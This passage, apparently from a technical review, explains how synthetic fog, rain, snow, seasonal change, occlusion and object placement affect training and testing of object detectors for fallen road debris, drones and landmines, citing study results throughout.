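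The other copy-paste result does not fit the explanation well. Copy-paste combined with changes to the whole image scored 52.9, slightly more than MixUp and almost the same as whole-image changes alone. If pasted edges did serious harm, they should have lowered this score too, unless the whole-image changes happened to hide them.

Contrast may be the better explanation. Simple copy-paste leaves every drone as crisp as on a clear day, whereas the methods that did better mostly alter the whole picture. MixUp lowers contrast in the same way as the fog formula, with a second photograph in place of the uniform fog light A. But Zamani and Abedini applied MixUp with a probability of only 0.1, and the best method kept brightness almost constant on this dataset, so that method's gain must come mainly from Mosaic, and contrast can't explain it. A direct test would train the detector on the same pasted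 drones with hard edges, soft edges and reduced contrast, then compare recall in fog.

The twentyfold contrast error doesn't arise in this experiment, since every background was clear. Insertion alone added only 4 points over training without augmentation, while ordinary changes to the whole image added 12.

### Adding fog to clear photographs

To add fog to a photograph, a program needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues started from pairs of pictures taken by two cameras side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, and the size of the shift gives the distance. The resulting depth maps had errors and large holes, which the team repaired as follows:

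1. They divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour.
2. They fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable distances.
3. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.
4. They computed t and smoothed it without blurring across the outlines in the photograph.

These repairs improved the results on semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with a class. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true labels on 101 real foggy pictures. A network trained only on clear images scored 34.9. Further training on fogged images raised this to 36.2 with crude hole filling and to 37.8 with the full procedure.

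The weather in the source photograph also matters, because sunny pictures have hard shadows and strong contrast that still look wrong after a program adds fog. A road-camera developer who wants computed fog should therefore start with pictures taken under overcast skies. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast pictures in which the program had taken the fog's brightness from the sky and not from, say, a white van. Of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 passed both checks.

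For object detection, the team trained an older detector, Fast R-CNN, on all 3,475 clear photographs and then further on the 550 fogged ones. On real fog, the AP for cars rose from 30.5 to 35.3 after training with light fog (β = 0.005) and to 34.6 with thicker fog (β = 0.01). For people it stayed at about 10. The test used only 33 pictures. The team also didn't try further training on the same 550 photographs without fog, so part of the improvement for cars may come from the extra training.

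The computed fog in training images should span the densities the detector will meet. In tests on computed fog, segmentation networks handled fog up to about the density in their training images and did worse in denser fog. On the real pictures, which mostly showed light or medium fog, training with denser fog (β = 0.02) gave a lower score than training with β = 0.005 or 0.01.

Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, replaced the photographs with 25,000 rendered street scenes, where the exact distances are known. They report better segmentation of real foggy scenes than with earlier methods, and say that combining their images with the earlier data improved it further.

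### Rain in the air

Rain veils distant objects as fog does, but more weakly. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, calculate the transmission as

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d),

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. They don't state the unit of d, but only kilometres give sensible results. At 50 millimetres per hour, which they class as heavy rain, t is 0.65 at 100 metres. Even at 200, a rate that outside the tropics usually lasts only minutes, it is 0.34, still well above the 0.135 of the fog in the ladder example.

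Close to the camera, drops appear as individual streaks. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drop 2 millimetres wide covers a full pixel only within 2 metres of the camera. Halder and colleagues calculated that in heavy rain just over 1 per cent of drops are large enough in the picture to cover a pixel. They render these one by one:

1. A simulator computes where each drop is and how far it falls during the exposure.
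2. The program projects this path into the picture, taking the camera's own motion into account.
3. It picks the best match from a library of 20 streak shapes, each with 10 variants for the way drops wobble, and stretches it to fit the path.
4. It sets the streak's brightness. A drop acts as a tiny lens with a field of view of 165 degrees, so the program adds 94 per cent of the average light in that field to 6 per cent of the average light from all around.
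5. It blurs the streak if the drop is out of focus and blends it into the picture according to how long the drop covers each pixel.
6. It restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Rain streaks are often brighter than what is behind them, because a drop gathers light from a wide area that usually includes sky, so they show up mainly against dark backgrounds. Longer exposures make longer streaks. A drop falling at 10 metres per second covers 2 centimetres in 1/500 of a second and 20 centimetres in 1/50, so the same shower leaves much longer streaks after dark, when exposures are longer. The developers should insert the ladder before adding the streaks, so that they cross it as well as the road.

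An overlay leaves out nearly all of this and draws the same pattern over the whole picture. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) shows examples from an existing test set for drone detection. The streaks do not vary with distance, the scenes keep their direct sunlight and sharp shadows, and sky and water take on unnatural colours. A uniform layer of haze also fails to account for distance. If the whole road is given the transmission correct for 100 metres, a dark ladder 10 metres away has a contrast of 0.027 instead of 0.164.

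Halder and colleagues tested six detectors on KITTI driving photographs with rendered rain added. At 200 millimetres per hour, every detector lost at least 12 per cent of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30 per cent. Rain affected the detectors more erratically than fog did, because a streak may cross an object or miss it.

They then trained Faster R-CNN further on rendered rain, increasing the rainfall from 25 to 100 millimetres per hour in four steps of 1,000 images, and tested it on real photographs from nuScenes, another driving dataset. Its mAP rose from 10.1 to 11.6 in rain and from 19.5 to 20.1 in clear weather, so the gap between the two conditions shrank only from 9.4 points to 8.5.

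### Wet ground and drops on the lens

The small improvement may have to do with how real rain looks in the test photographs. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020), a longer follow-up, describes the rainy nuScenes images as dark and gloomy, with out-of-focus drops on the lens but no visible streaks of falling rain. The paper's text and table give different scores for a detector on these images, but in both, rain cuts mAP by at least half.

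Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model wet surfaces or splashes, which would require knowing the shape and material of every surface. Water soaks into asphalt and soil and darkens them. If the asphalt's reflectance drops from 0.4 to 0.25 while a metal ladder's stays at 0.2, the contrast between them falls from 0.2 to 0.05, even when no rain is falling.

A film of water also reflects like a mirror, more strongly at shallow viewing angles. Smooth water reflects about 2 per cent of the light when the camera looks straight down and about half when a camera 6 metres up looks at a spot 60 metres along the road. A wet carriageway can therefore show the sky, headlamps and an upside-down copy of any upright object in the road camera's images, so a ladder pasted onto the road needs a reflection too. The same rain mostly makes the soil darker in the mine-search drone's images.

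Wetness also matters to human viewers. Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, pictures with rendered streaks and haze 0.44, and pictures from a generative model trained to make clear scenes rainy 0.68. That model adds a wet sheen but no visible falling rain. A convincing picture can still contain false information about the scene, and the model drew the reflection of a pole where no pole stood. It also blurred the whole picture and gave no control over the amount of rain.

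Drops on the lens are too close to be in focus, so each one appears as a blurred patch that hides or distorts what is behind it. On a fixed camera, a drop stays over the same part of the road until it runs or dries. The developers can imitate this without a depth map by blurring patches of the finished picture, including any part of the ladder under them.

### Snow and the seasons

A program can render falling snow much as it renders rain. It scatters flakes through the space in front of the camera, scales each by its distance, and draws it only where the depth map shows nothing nearer. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-millimetre flake is 2.5 pixels wide at 2 metres and half a pixel wide at 10 metres, where it blends with other flakes into a haze. Flakes fall at about 1 metre per second, so they look like pale spots in a short exposure, whereas faster raindrops leave streaks.

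Snow on the ground changes the image more. Fresh snow reflects most of the light that reaches it, and a camera that sets its exposure for a white field makes everything else look dark. To add snow, a program has to find the surfaces that face upwards with nothing above them. It also has to put snow on the inserted object, because a clean mine on fresh snow would look as if someone had just put it there. If the snow is deeper than the mine is tall, it hides the mine, and the program has to delete the mine's bounding box.

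Plants change the background over the year, even in fine weather. An olive-green casing blends in with grass in May and may stand out against straw-coloured grass in January. A detector trained only on pictures taken in May can't learn how the casing looks in January. Growing plants also hide objects.

Recolouring the leaves can turn a summer photograph into a passable autumn one. Winter is harder because bare branches reveal what was behind the foliage, which the summer photograph doesn't show. A mine-clearance team that can't wait for winter could build a 3D scene and remove the leaves from it.

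### A dataset that varies season and weather

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch took the 3D approach to detecting flying drones, the same task as Zamani and Abedini's. They started from the dataset in *SynDroneVision* (Lenhard, Weinmann and colleagues, 2024), which contains 140,038 images rendered with a game engine. The images vary in background, drone model and lighting, from dawn to dusk and from blue to overcast skies, but none show rain, snow or fog.

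For SynDroneVision-Weather, the team re-rendered frames from 15 of the 72 original sequences, set in three urban environments, keeping the drone's path and the camera the same. Trees had green leaves for spring and summer, yellow-brown leaves for autumn, and no leaves or a layer of snow for winter. Where an environment had no winter trees, the team replaced the plants. They also adjusted the sun, clouds and colour of the light to suit each condition.

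The new dataset has 55,187 images: 15,997 with rain, 14,797 with fog, 7,596 with both, 6,000 with snow, 5,997 with falling leaves and 4,800 in sunshine. Most kinds of weather have a light and a heavy version. Snow occurs only in winter and falling leaves only in autumn, so there are no combinations such as a blizzard among green trees. The images don't show drops on the lens.

Each new image has a partner in the original dataset with the drone in the same place, so Lenhard and colleagues could measure how weather affects detection. They tested YOLO detectors trained on the original dataset and on real photographs, without any of the new images. The largest losses were in snow and fog, where mAP at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25 fell by about 8 and 6 points. The share of missed drones rose by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of false boxes hardly changed. Rain did moderate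 harm. Falling leaves barely affected mAP but caused more false alarms.

The pairing is close but doesn't completely isolate the effect of weather. The original sequences show trees in full leaf, so the loss in snow also includes the effects of bare trees and different light. A comparison with the sunny winter images would separate these effects from that of the snow.

The team next added the new images to the training set and tested seven YOLO detectors and FusionNet, a detector designed to find drones that blend in with trees and buildings, on real photographs. LRDDv1 and LRDDv2 contain images of distant drones. DUT Anti-UAV is a general collection, and part of it was in the training set. The team recorded the images from the two fixed sites itself. In the table, the YOLO rows are averages over the seven detectors, and each cell gives the score without and then with the added images.

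| Detector and real test images | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Drones missed (%) | False boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, LRDDv1 | 44.1 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 46.9 | 4.0 → 2.3 |
| YOLO, LRDDv2 | 50.1 → 50.5 | 63.9 → 63.4 | 9.6 → 7.0 |
| YOLO, DUT Anti-UAV | 94.1 → 95.2 | 9.8 → 5.4 | 2.6 → 4.6 |
| FusionNet, LRDDv1 | 57.8 → 57.1 | 31.0 → 31.4 | 5.6 → 5.4 |
| FusionNet, LRDDv2 | 50.7 → 53.0 | 51.5 → 49.1 | 27.0 → 23.5 |
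| FusionNet, DUT Anti-UAV | 96.7 → 96.7 | 4.5 → 4.0 | 3.2 → 3.2 |
| FusionNet, site 1, summer | 74.3 → 79.4 | 31.3 → 32.6 | 8.3 → 0.4 |
| FusionNet, site 1, winter | 82.7 → 83.6 | 20.8 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.4 |
| FusionNet, site 2, summer | 90.9 → 90.1 | 7.6 → 6.1 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| FusionNet, site 2, winter | 74.9 → 67.5 | 2.5 → 2.8 | 5.4 → 0.6 |

All these photographs show clear or overcast weather, because the team found too few real recordings of drones in visible rain, snow or fog. The table therefore measures whether synthetic weather helps on ordinary days and in different seasons, but provides no evidence about real storms.

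The biggest improvement, almost 13 points for YOLO on LRDDv1, came with almost no change in the number of missed drones. Lenhard and colleagues attribute it mainly to better-placed boxes and better confidence scores. FusionNet, which was already ahead on these images, did not improve. In their summary, the team reports fewer missed drones and fewer false alarms, which is true for many of the rows. On DUT Anti-UAV, however, the YOLO detectors missed fewer drones, but six of the seven produced a larger share of false boxes.

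The two fixed sites come closest to a real test of season, since the camera stayed in the same place in summer and winter. But at site 2, most drones were medium-sized in the picture in summer and nearly all were small in winter, so a difference between the seasons there may reflect the drones' distance from the camera as much as the leaves.

Adding images also enlarges the training set, so the team also trained FusionNet with the new images replacing an equal number of original ones, using five random selections. At site 1 in summer, replacement raised mAP from 74.3 to an average of 78.7, compared with 79.4 when the images were added, so variety accounts for most of the gain at that site. On the three public collections, replacement changed mAP by less than a point. At site 2 in winter, the five runs had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, as large as the drop in the table, so that drop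 may be due to chance.

Very small drones remained hard to find regardless of the training images. On LRDDv2, adding the weather images raised FusionNet's mAP for the smallest drones only from 12.5 to 13.3. Cutting each test picture into overlapping tiles and searching them at full resolution instead raised it to 31.2. But tiling also made large drones harder to locate, increased the share of false boxes from 23.5 to 42.6 per cent, and took more than four times as long.

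## Occlusion

Occlusion happens when something between an object and the camera covers part of the object. A lorry stopped in front of a ladder blocks the light from some parts of the ladder completely and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas fog weakens the light from every part. The usual occluders are vehicles, railings and signs on a road, and grass, leaves and branches over a minefield.

Truncation looks like occlusion, but the edge of the picture cuts the object off and nothing covers it. With low contrast, light from the whole object reaches the camera but differs little from the light around it. With camouflage, the object's colours and texture resemble the background, even in good light. The remedies differ too, since a longer exposure can make a dim ladder visible but cannot reveal the half behind a lorry. Some coverings, such as a net draped over an object, both hide parts of it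 and imitate the background.

### Visible and full masks

An occluded object has two masks. The visible mask, also known as the modal mask, contains the pixels where the camera recorded the object. The full or amodal mask contains every pixel the object would occupy if nothing stood in front of it. *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), a survey, defines the full mask as the union of the visible mask and the mask of the hidden part. The visible fraction is

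v = area of the visible mask / area of the full mask.

If a ladder would cover 6,000 pixels and a lorry hides 2,400 of them, the visible share, v, is 0.6. *Semantic Segmentation for Partially Occluded Apple Trees Based on Deep Learning* (2020) instead uses the hidden share, the part of a branch behind leaves, as a measure of how hard the branch is to outline.

Objects with the same visible fraction can have very different bounding boxes around their visible parts. If a lorry hides the right-hand 40 per cent of a ladder lying across the lane, a box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.6 with a box around the whole ladder, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If the thin bars of a railing also hide 40 per cent of the ladder but leave both ends in view, the two boxes are identical.

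A person can trace the visible mask but has to guess the full one. *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild* (2023) avoids the guesswork by using 3D scans of the photographed scenes. Its program projects all the objects onto the picture together to get the visible masks, then each object separately to get the full masks. If an object's full mask is larger than its visible mask, something must be in front of it, as in one example where a bed hides part of a chair.

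Synthetic images make it easier to label the full shape of a partly hidden object. A photograph of a half-hidden ladder doesn't show the rest of it, so *Amodal Instance Segmentation* (2016) starts with a visible object, covers part of it with a synthetic occluder, and keeps the object's original mask as the full mask in the new picture. The source photograph should show the object unobstructed, or the "full" mask will lack whatever was already hidden.

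Measuring the visible fraction also allows finer tests. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) criticises earlier definitions of occlusion levels as broad, subjective and inconsistent. It tested seven pedestrian detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99 per cent, and performance fell as less of the person was visible. Detectors built for speed could produce many false positives at higher levels of occlusion.

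### Why a pasted object lies on top

A plain paste replaces the background's pixels with the object's, including those of any railing or grass in that spot. A pasted ladder can therefore hide a car in the background but can't be hidden by one. A ladder meant to lie behind a railing appears in front of it, but at the size of a more distant object.

Unless the program adds an occluder or lets the ladder run off the edge of the frame, every inserted ladder is fully visible, so the training data contains no partly hidden ladders. Adding more backgrounds doesn't help, even if they are full of tall grass or parked lorries, because the program always pastes the ladder on top.

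Dwibedi and colleagues addressed this by letting pasted products overlap each other, up to an IoU of 0.75 between their boxes. They also let the edge of the picture cut off some products, keeping at least a quarter of each box inside it. Together, these changes produced the improvement of about 10 points reported earlier for overlapping objects, so some of it may come from truncation. The occluders were other products, which suits a crowded kitchen counter but does little to train a detector for grass, which covers an object in many thin strips.

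### Adding an occluder as another layer

To put something in front of the object, the program composites twice:

I₁ = M·O + (1 − M)·B

I′ = K·C + (1 − K)·I₁.

The first line is the ordinary paste of the object O, with mask M, onto the background B. In the second, C is a picture of the occluder and K is its mask. The object's visible mask is M·(1 − K), and its full mask is still M. The program can therefore compute the visible fraction exactly and write a bounding box around either the visible part or the whole object, whichever matches the real labels.

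The occluder can come from the background photograph itself. Then C is B, and the two steps reduce to an ordinary paste with the mask M·(1 − K), which leaves out the part of the ladder behind the railing. The railing keeps its own light, noise and sharpness. This is especially convenient for the fixed road camera, because its developers can outline the railing once and reuse the mask in frames from every hour and season, as long as the camera doesn't move.

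Grass is harder to mask. In a drone image where each pixel spans 1 centimetre of ground, a blade 3 millimetres wide fills less than a third of a pixel, so K should be about 0.3 there. With a blade brightness of 0.5 and a mine brightness of 0.2, the pixel should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, but a hard mask would make it either 0.5 or 0.2. Cut-out grass also tends to include a fringe of the soil or sky behind it.

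Object-level methods can partly reproduce occlusion through layering, because occlusion changes only a small part of the picture. Hiding half of a 6,000-pixel ladder changes 3,000 pixels, while turning the same frame from day to night changes all two million, including those in shadows and reflections far from the ladder.

Pasting grass over a synthetic mine only partly reproduces occlusion. The pasted grass doesn't shade the mine as real grass would, and an occluder cut from a sunny picture looks wrong in a cloudy scene. Occluders also come from a limited pool, so a detector trained with short spring grass won't be prepared for the same field in July. If the program adds grass only where it has placed a mine, the detector can learn to look for pasted grass instead. Putting similar tufts on empty ground removes that clue, much as adding unlabelled distractors stops pasted edges from indicating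 a labelled object.

### Ways to hide part of an object

| Method | What covers the object | Does the label stay valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | rectangles or bars filled with a flat colour or noise | yes, unless they hide the whole object |
| Pasted occluders | cut-outs or renderings of other things | yes, and the visible mask is known |
| Occluders placed in 3D | plants or railings at a known distance from the camera | yes, with exact masks |
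| Generative editing | whatever the model draws | only if the object keeps its shape and place |

Random erasing takes the least effort because it needs no pictures of occluders. *PedHunter* (2019) uses a version designed for pedestrians. It notes that more than half of the people in CityPersons, a street dataset, are less than 20 per cent occluded, so a detector has few examples of heavier occlusion to learn from. In half of the training examples, the method blanks one part of the body other than the head, about a fifth of the person. This blanks about 10 per cent of the pedestrian area overall, which *PedHunter* argues is too little to make the detector focus too much on the blank patches.

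Results with erasing are mixed. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) notes that some earlier erasing methods helped networks locate objects but not classify them. It suggests that the test images contained no occlusion, so they couldn't reveal any added robustness. The paper did get consistent improvements by training sufficiently powerful networks on batches that included several versions of the same image.

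*Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) added thermal images covered with rectangles to its training set. The rectangles were between 1 and 35 pixels wide and high, and were filled with temperatures sampled from the background. Adding these images didn't improve detection in single pictures. A lack of occlusion in the test pictures is a less likely explanation for this result, because the paper deals with finding people beneath forest.

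The labels may have been part of the problem. The program set each picture's occlusion density at random between 0 and 100 per cent, and the largest rectangles were about the size of a person's bounding box, so some labels probably marked people who were completely hidden. The rectangles also look nothing like branches. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) concludes from its own tests that coping with uniform masks doesn't guarantee robustness to real occlusion.

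Pasted occluders have more natural outlines and textures. *Category-Level Pose Retrieval with Contrastive Features Learnt with Occlusion Augmentation* (2022) cuts objects of 20 categories out of a photograph collection and pastes one to eight of them into each training picture. It excludes cut-outs of the target's own class, since a car pasted over another car would confuse the training signal. Grass cut-outs used to train a mine detector would cause the same problem if they contained mines, so they need checking too.

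*An Annotation Saved is an Annotation Earned* (2019) renders a random object over each target to hide 10 to 30 per cent of it. It then applies blur and noise to the finished picture, so that a difference in image quality between the target, the occluder and the background can't reveal the target. The occlusion layer therefore provides no examples of targets that are half hidden or more, because it never covers more than 30 per cent.

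In a 3D scene, the renderer draws the nearest surface at each pixel, so grass can pass both in front of a mine and behind it. Malizia and colleagues place mines among 3D plants and get the visible fraction of each mine from the geometry.

Generative editing can draw leaves that match the lighting and cast plausible shadows, but it may also repaint the object. When Malizia and colleagues let a diffusion model alter their mines without restriction, the mines disappeared into the vegetation, most completely where plants already hid much of them. The bounding boxes then marked mines that were no longer there. A developer who edits photographs this way needs to inspect the results or protect the visible part of the object from changes.

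### Black bars and realistic concealment

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested how realistic an occluder has to be, using vehicles concealed by foliage, netting or a surface pattern. They started from a pretrained detector and 360 photographs of unconcealed vehicles. They made one set of additional training images by laying parallel black bars across the photographs, covering 20 to 40 per cent of each picture, and another by using a generative model to add concealment to the vehicles. They tried different proportions of altered images and ran every experiment three times. A mixture of one quarter altered images and three quarters unconcealed photographs worked best.

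For that mixture and for unconcealed photographs alone, the table gives mAP on real photographs, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Additional training images | Unconcealed | All concealed | Foliage | Netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 |
| Generated concealment | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Bars and generated concealment | 85.6 | 69.9 | – | – |

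Training with black bars recovered 5.8 points of the 29.8-point gap between concealed and unconcealed vehicles, so even crude occlusion helps. Training with generated concealment recovered 13.1 points. Adding bars to the generated images brought no further gain, which suggests that the detector already learns from those images what it could learn from the bars.

Realism helped most for foliage, where the generated images scored 15.6 points above the bars, and less for netting, where the gap was 6.3. The advantage disappeared for surface patterns, which the model drew poorly. There the bars scored 71.2 and the generated images 70.9, both below the 75.4 of the detector trained without either. A different generative model averaged 61.4 over all concealed vehicles, slightly less than the bars. A developer therefore can't assume that a generated occluder will beat a black rectangle unless it looks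 realistic.

One reason for caution is that some edits changed a vehicle's outline, left out parts of it or added objects. The team removed these images from the dataset. It also used another detector to generate the new bounding boxes and corrected them by eye, so the method still needs some manual work.

The test set of concealed vehicles had only 303 images, and all the results come from one detector. The concealed and unconcealed photographs show different scenes, so part of the 29.8-point gap may have causes other than concealment. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. With a mine in grass, the difficult part is finding it, so improvements of this size may not carry over to mines.

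### What bars cannot supply

According to *Amodal Instance Segmentation*, a system handling occlusion has to respond to the weak signal from the small part of the object still in view and resist the strong signals from whatever is in front. Black bars give a detector plenty of practice at responding to a partial signal but little at resisting a misleading one, because a bar is straight, uniformly black and easy to recognise as irrelevant.

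A leaf has its own colours and edges, some of which resemble the edge of a mine, and its shadow may look like another edge. Leaves also divide the visible part of a mine into small, irregular pieces that the detector has to recognise as one object. Bars don't reproduce the usual position of occluders either, because a bar can cross a mine anywhere, whereas grass grows up around it from the ground.

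This kind of occlusion is also particularly difficult in real photographs. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) assembled about 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object, sorted by whether the object was fully visible, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. Networks and people had to name the object but not locate it. The best networks did only modestly worse than people overall. But diffuse occluders such as fences and leaves, which show the object through gaps, could reduce the networks' accuracy much more than people's. Older convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, were affected most.

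### Grass over small objects

Baur, Dewey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection*, used synthetic occlusion to predict where a detector will fail. They generated grass growing over an object and measured how the detection rate changed as the grass covered more. They then combined the result with measurements of real vegetation to make a map:

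1. A drone takes overlapping photographs, from which software computes a digital surface model, a height map of the ground and everything on it.
2. An algorithm extracts the height of the plants and the foliar cover, the share of the ground that leaves hide from above.
3. The model converts the cover at each place into an expected recall, which the team calls detectability.
4. The program lays these values over an orthomosaic, a map-like picture stitched together from the photographs.

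Viewed from straight above, only plants taller than an object can hide its top. For an object 4 centimetres tall, the relevant figure is therefore the cover from vegetation at least 4 centimetres high.

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, is a natural way to link cover to recall:

recall(c) = R / (1 + exp(k·(c − c₅₀))).

Here c is the percentage of the object that plants cover, R is close to the recall with no cover, c₅₀ is the cover at which recall has dropped to half of R, and k sets how abruptly recall drops. With made-up values of R = 1, c₅₀ = 50 and k = 0.1, recall is 0.99 with no cover, 0.95 at 20 per cent, 0.73 at 40 per cent and 0.05 at 80 per cent. The first few blades barely lower recall, but it falls quickly once the visible parts of the object are no longer enough to detect it.

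Average cover can be misleading because of the curve's shape. If every object has 20 per cent cover, recall in the example is 0.95. If half the objects have no cover and half have 40 per cent, the average cover is the same, but recall is 0.86.

Baur and colleagues tested the model on real pictures of unexploded ordnance in nine environments. The table compares the predicted detectability of a 4-centimetre object with the share of objects the detector found.

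| Environment | Mean plant height (cm) | Cover from plants of 4 cm or more (%) | Predicted detectability (%) | Found | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin | 0.9 | 0.6 | 99.1 | 71 of 75 | 95 |
| Dirt | 0.7 | 1.4 | 99.1 | 95 of 100 | 95 |
| Gravel | 1.2 | 1.6 | 99.1 | 60 of 75 | 80 |
| Salt flats | 1.1 | 3.8 | 99.0 | 25 of 30 | 83 |
| Farm field | 6.2 | 4.2 | 98.4 | 60 of 72 | 83 |
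| Grass and dirt | 3.3 | 5.6 | 97.8 | 77 of 100 | 77 |
| Grass and dirt (2) | 3.4 | 7.8 | 96.7 | 83 of 99 | 84 |
| Flower field | 13.3 | 20.0 | 81.0 | 65 of 100 | 65 |
| High vegetation | 12.4 | 19.6 | 77.9 | 55 of 100 | 55 |

The model correctly ranks the two most overgrown environments as the worst, in the right order. Their average cover was nearly the same, but it varied more in the high vegetation, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points against 12.9 in the flower field. This fits the effect of patchy cover in the example. Height alone would have been a poorer guide, since plants on the farm field were almost twice as tall as at the second grass-and-dirt site but covered less of the ground.

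The predictions are too optimistic everywhere. On gravel, plants hid almost nothing, yet the detector missed one object in five, possibly because some stones resemble ordnance, which a model based only on vegetation would not account for. The detector found 90 per cent of the objects in the four environments with less than 4 per cent cover and 60 per cent in the two most overgrown, whereas predicted detectability fell only from 99 to about 79 per cent. However, the sites differ in more than their plants. The figures apply to objects 4 centimetres tall, and shorter grass is enough to hide flatter ones.

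A map of detectability changes how a search team should interpret an empty result. Suppose a patch of ground has a 10 per cent chance of containing a mine, and a detector that gives no false alarms reports nothing there. If the detector would find a mine 99 per cent of the time, the chance that one is present drops to about 0.1 per cent. If dense grass lowers detectability to 30 per cent, the empty result only reduces the chance to about 7 per cent.

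### When the evidence is gone

If leaves completely hide a mine and nothing around it looks different, the picture is the same as it would be without the mine. No detector can tell the two pictures apart, whatever images it was trained on. If leaves hide one mine in ten in this way, recall can't exceed 90 per cent except by guessing.

Labels on completely hidden objects also harm training, because they penalise the detector for treating ordinary grass as background. After adding occluders, the program should remove any object with too little left to recognise. The number of visible pixels is a better criterion than the visible fraction. At half a centimetre per pixel, a round mine 7 centimetres across covers about 150 pixels, so a visible fraction of 0.1 leaves about 15 visible pixels, probably in scattered specks. A ladder covering 6,000 pixels would still have 600 visible at the same fraction.

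When an object is partly hidden, it is hard to know how much of the lost accuracy better training could recover. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model may do worse when information is missing. Nobody has an optimal model, so they used 20 people as a stand-in. If people can still name an object behind leaves and a network can't, the picture contains evidence that the network failed to use, and more realistic occlusion in training may help. If people fail as well, a different picture would probably help more. People aren't a strict upper limit, however, since a network might detect faint patterns that they miss.

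The road camera often gets a clear view once the lorry drives on. Over a minefield, the drone can photograph the same spot from several directions. If each view hides a given point with probability D, independently of the others, all n views hide it with probability Dⁿ. With D = 0.7 and five views, 17 per cent of points are hidden in every view. The real benefit is smaller, because many of the same blades of grass block neighbouring views and a tilted camera looks through more grass than one pointing straight down. Airborne optical sectioning, the technique in the search-and-rescue study, combines pictures from many positions to reveal what the trees hide in any single picture.

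Using a different sensor may not solve the problem. Baur's doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025), which includes the vegetation study, compares drone-borne colour, thermal, multispectral, lidar, radar and other sensors on a test field with 143 pieces of ordnance. Colour images were the most accurate for objects on the surface. That result covers surface targets in general, so another sensor may still do better under tall grass. The thesis proposes using the vegetation model to choose where and at what time of year to fly, which for many fields would mean before the grass grows or after it dies back.

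## How objects and cameras are placed

Even in good light and clear air, with nothing in the way, a detector can miss a mine because it lies at an odd angle, has partly sunk into the soil, or is seen from a height missing from the training images. Emplacement is how an object sits in its surroundings. Camera placement is the height, angle and distance from which the camera views the scene. The lens also affects how large an object looks, so it belongs with camera placement.

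| | Factor | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Emplacement | Position | which surface surrounds the object |
| | Tilt and rotation | which sides show, and in what outline |
| | Contact with the ground | a dark line of shadow where the two meet |
| | Partial burial | soil or mud replaces part of the outline |
| | Weathering | faded paint, rust, dirt |
| | Spacing | how many objects share a frame, and whether they overlap |
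| Camera placement | Height and distance | how many pixels the object covers |
| | Angle | foreshortening, and how much grass is in the line of sight |
| | Lens | field of view, and distortion near the edges |

### How an object sits on the ground

A flat, round object 12 cm across looks like a circle from directly above. If it tilts by 60 degrees, it looks like an ellipse 12 cm long and 6 cm wide, since 12 × cos 60° = 6. A developer can squash a cut-out to get this outline, but the result won't show the object's side, which comes into view as the object tilts.

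A program can imitate partial burial the same way it imitates occlusion, by removing the buried part from the object's mask. The edge is harder to imitate because soil piles up unevenly against an object and leaves dirt on the part that still shows. A clean cut through the mask looks like a broken object lying on top of the ground. With a 3D model, the program can lower the object into the ground, and the renderer hides whatever is below the surface.

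Lekhak and colleagues describe an earlier drone study of the PFM-1, or butterfly mine, a small plastic mine. The detector did worse when soil partly covered the mines or plants hid their surface. Its accuracy was 99.3 per cent on a partly withheld test set and 71.5 per cent on a completely withheld one, though burial was only one cause of that drop.

Few datasets vary age or burial systematically, and the colour and thermal study by Gallagher and colleagues tested neither. A new inert replica is cleaner and more evenly coloured than a casing that has spent years outdoors, so a cut-out of the replica also looks cleaner and more even.

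If a van loses its load, several objects may land close together on the road. Many detectors delete any box that overlaps strongly with a more confident box of the same class, so two ladders lying across each other may produce only one detection.

### Pixels on target

For a camera that points straight down, each pixel covers a patch of ground whose width is the ground sample distance,

g = H / f,

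where H is the camera's height and f is its focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a height of 5 metres, g is 0.5 cm, and an object 12 cm across spans 24 pixels. At three times the height, g is 1.5 cm and the object spans 8 pixels. Its bounding box shrinks from 576 pixels to 64, so a ninth as many are left to show its shape and markings.

A small error in position also lowers IoU more for the smaller object. If a predicted box is 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low, its IoU is 0.72 for the 24-pixel object but 0.39 for the 8-pixel one, which would not count as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

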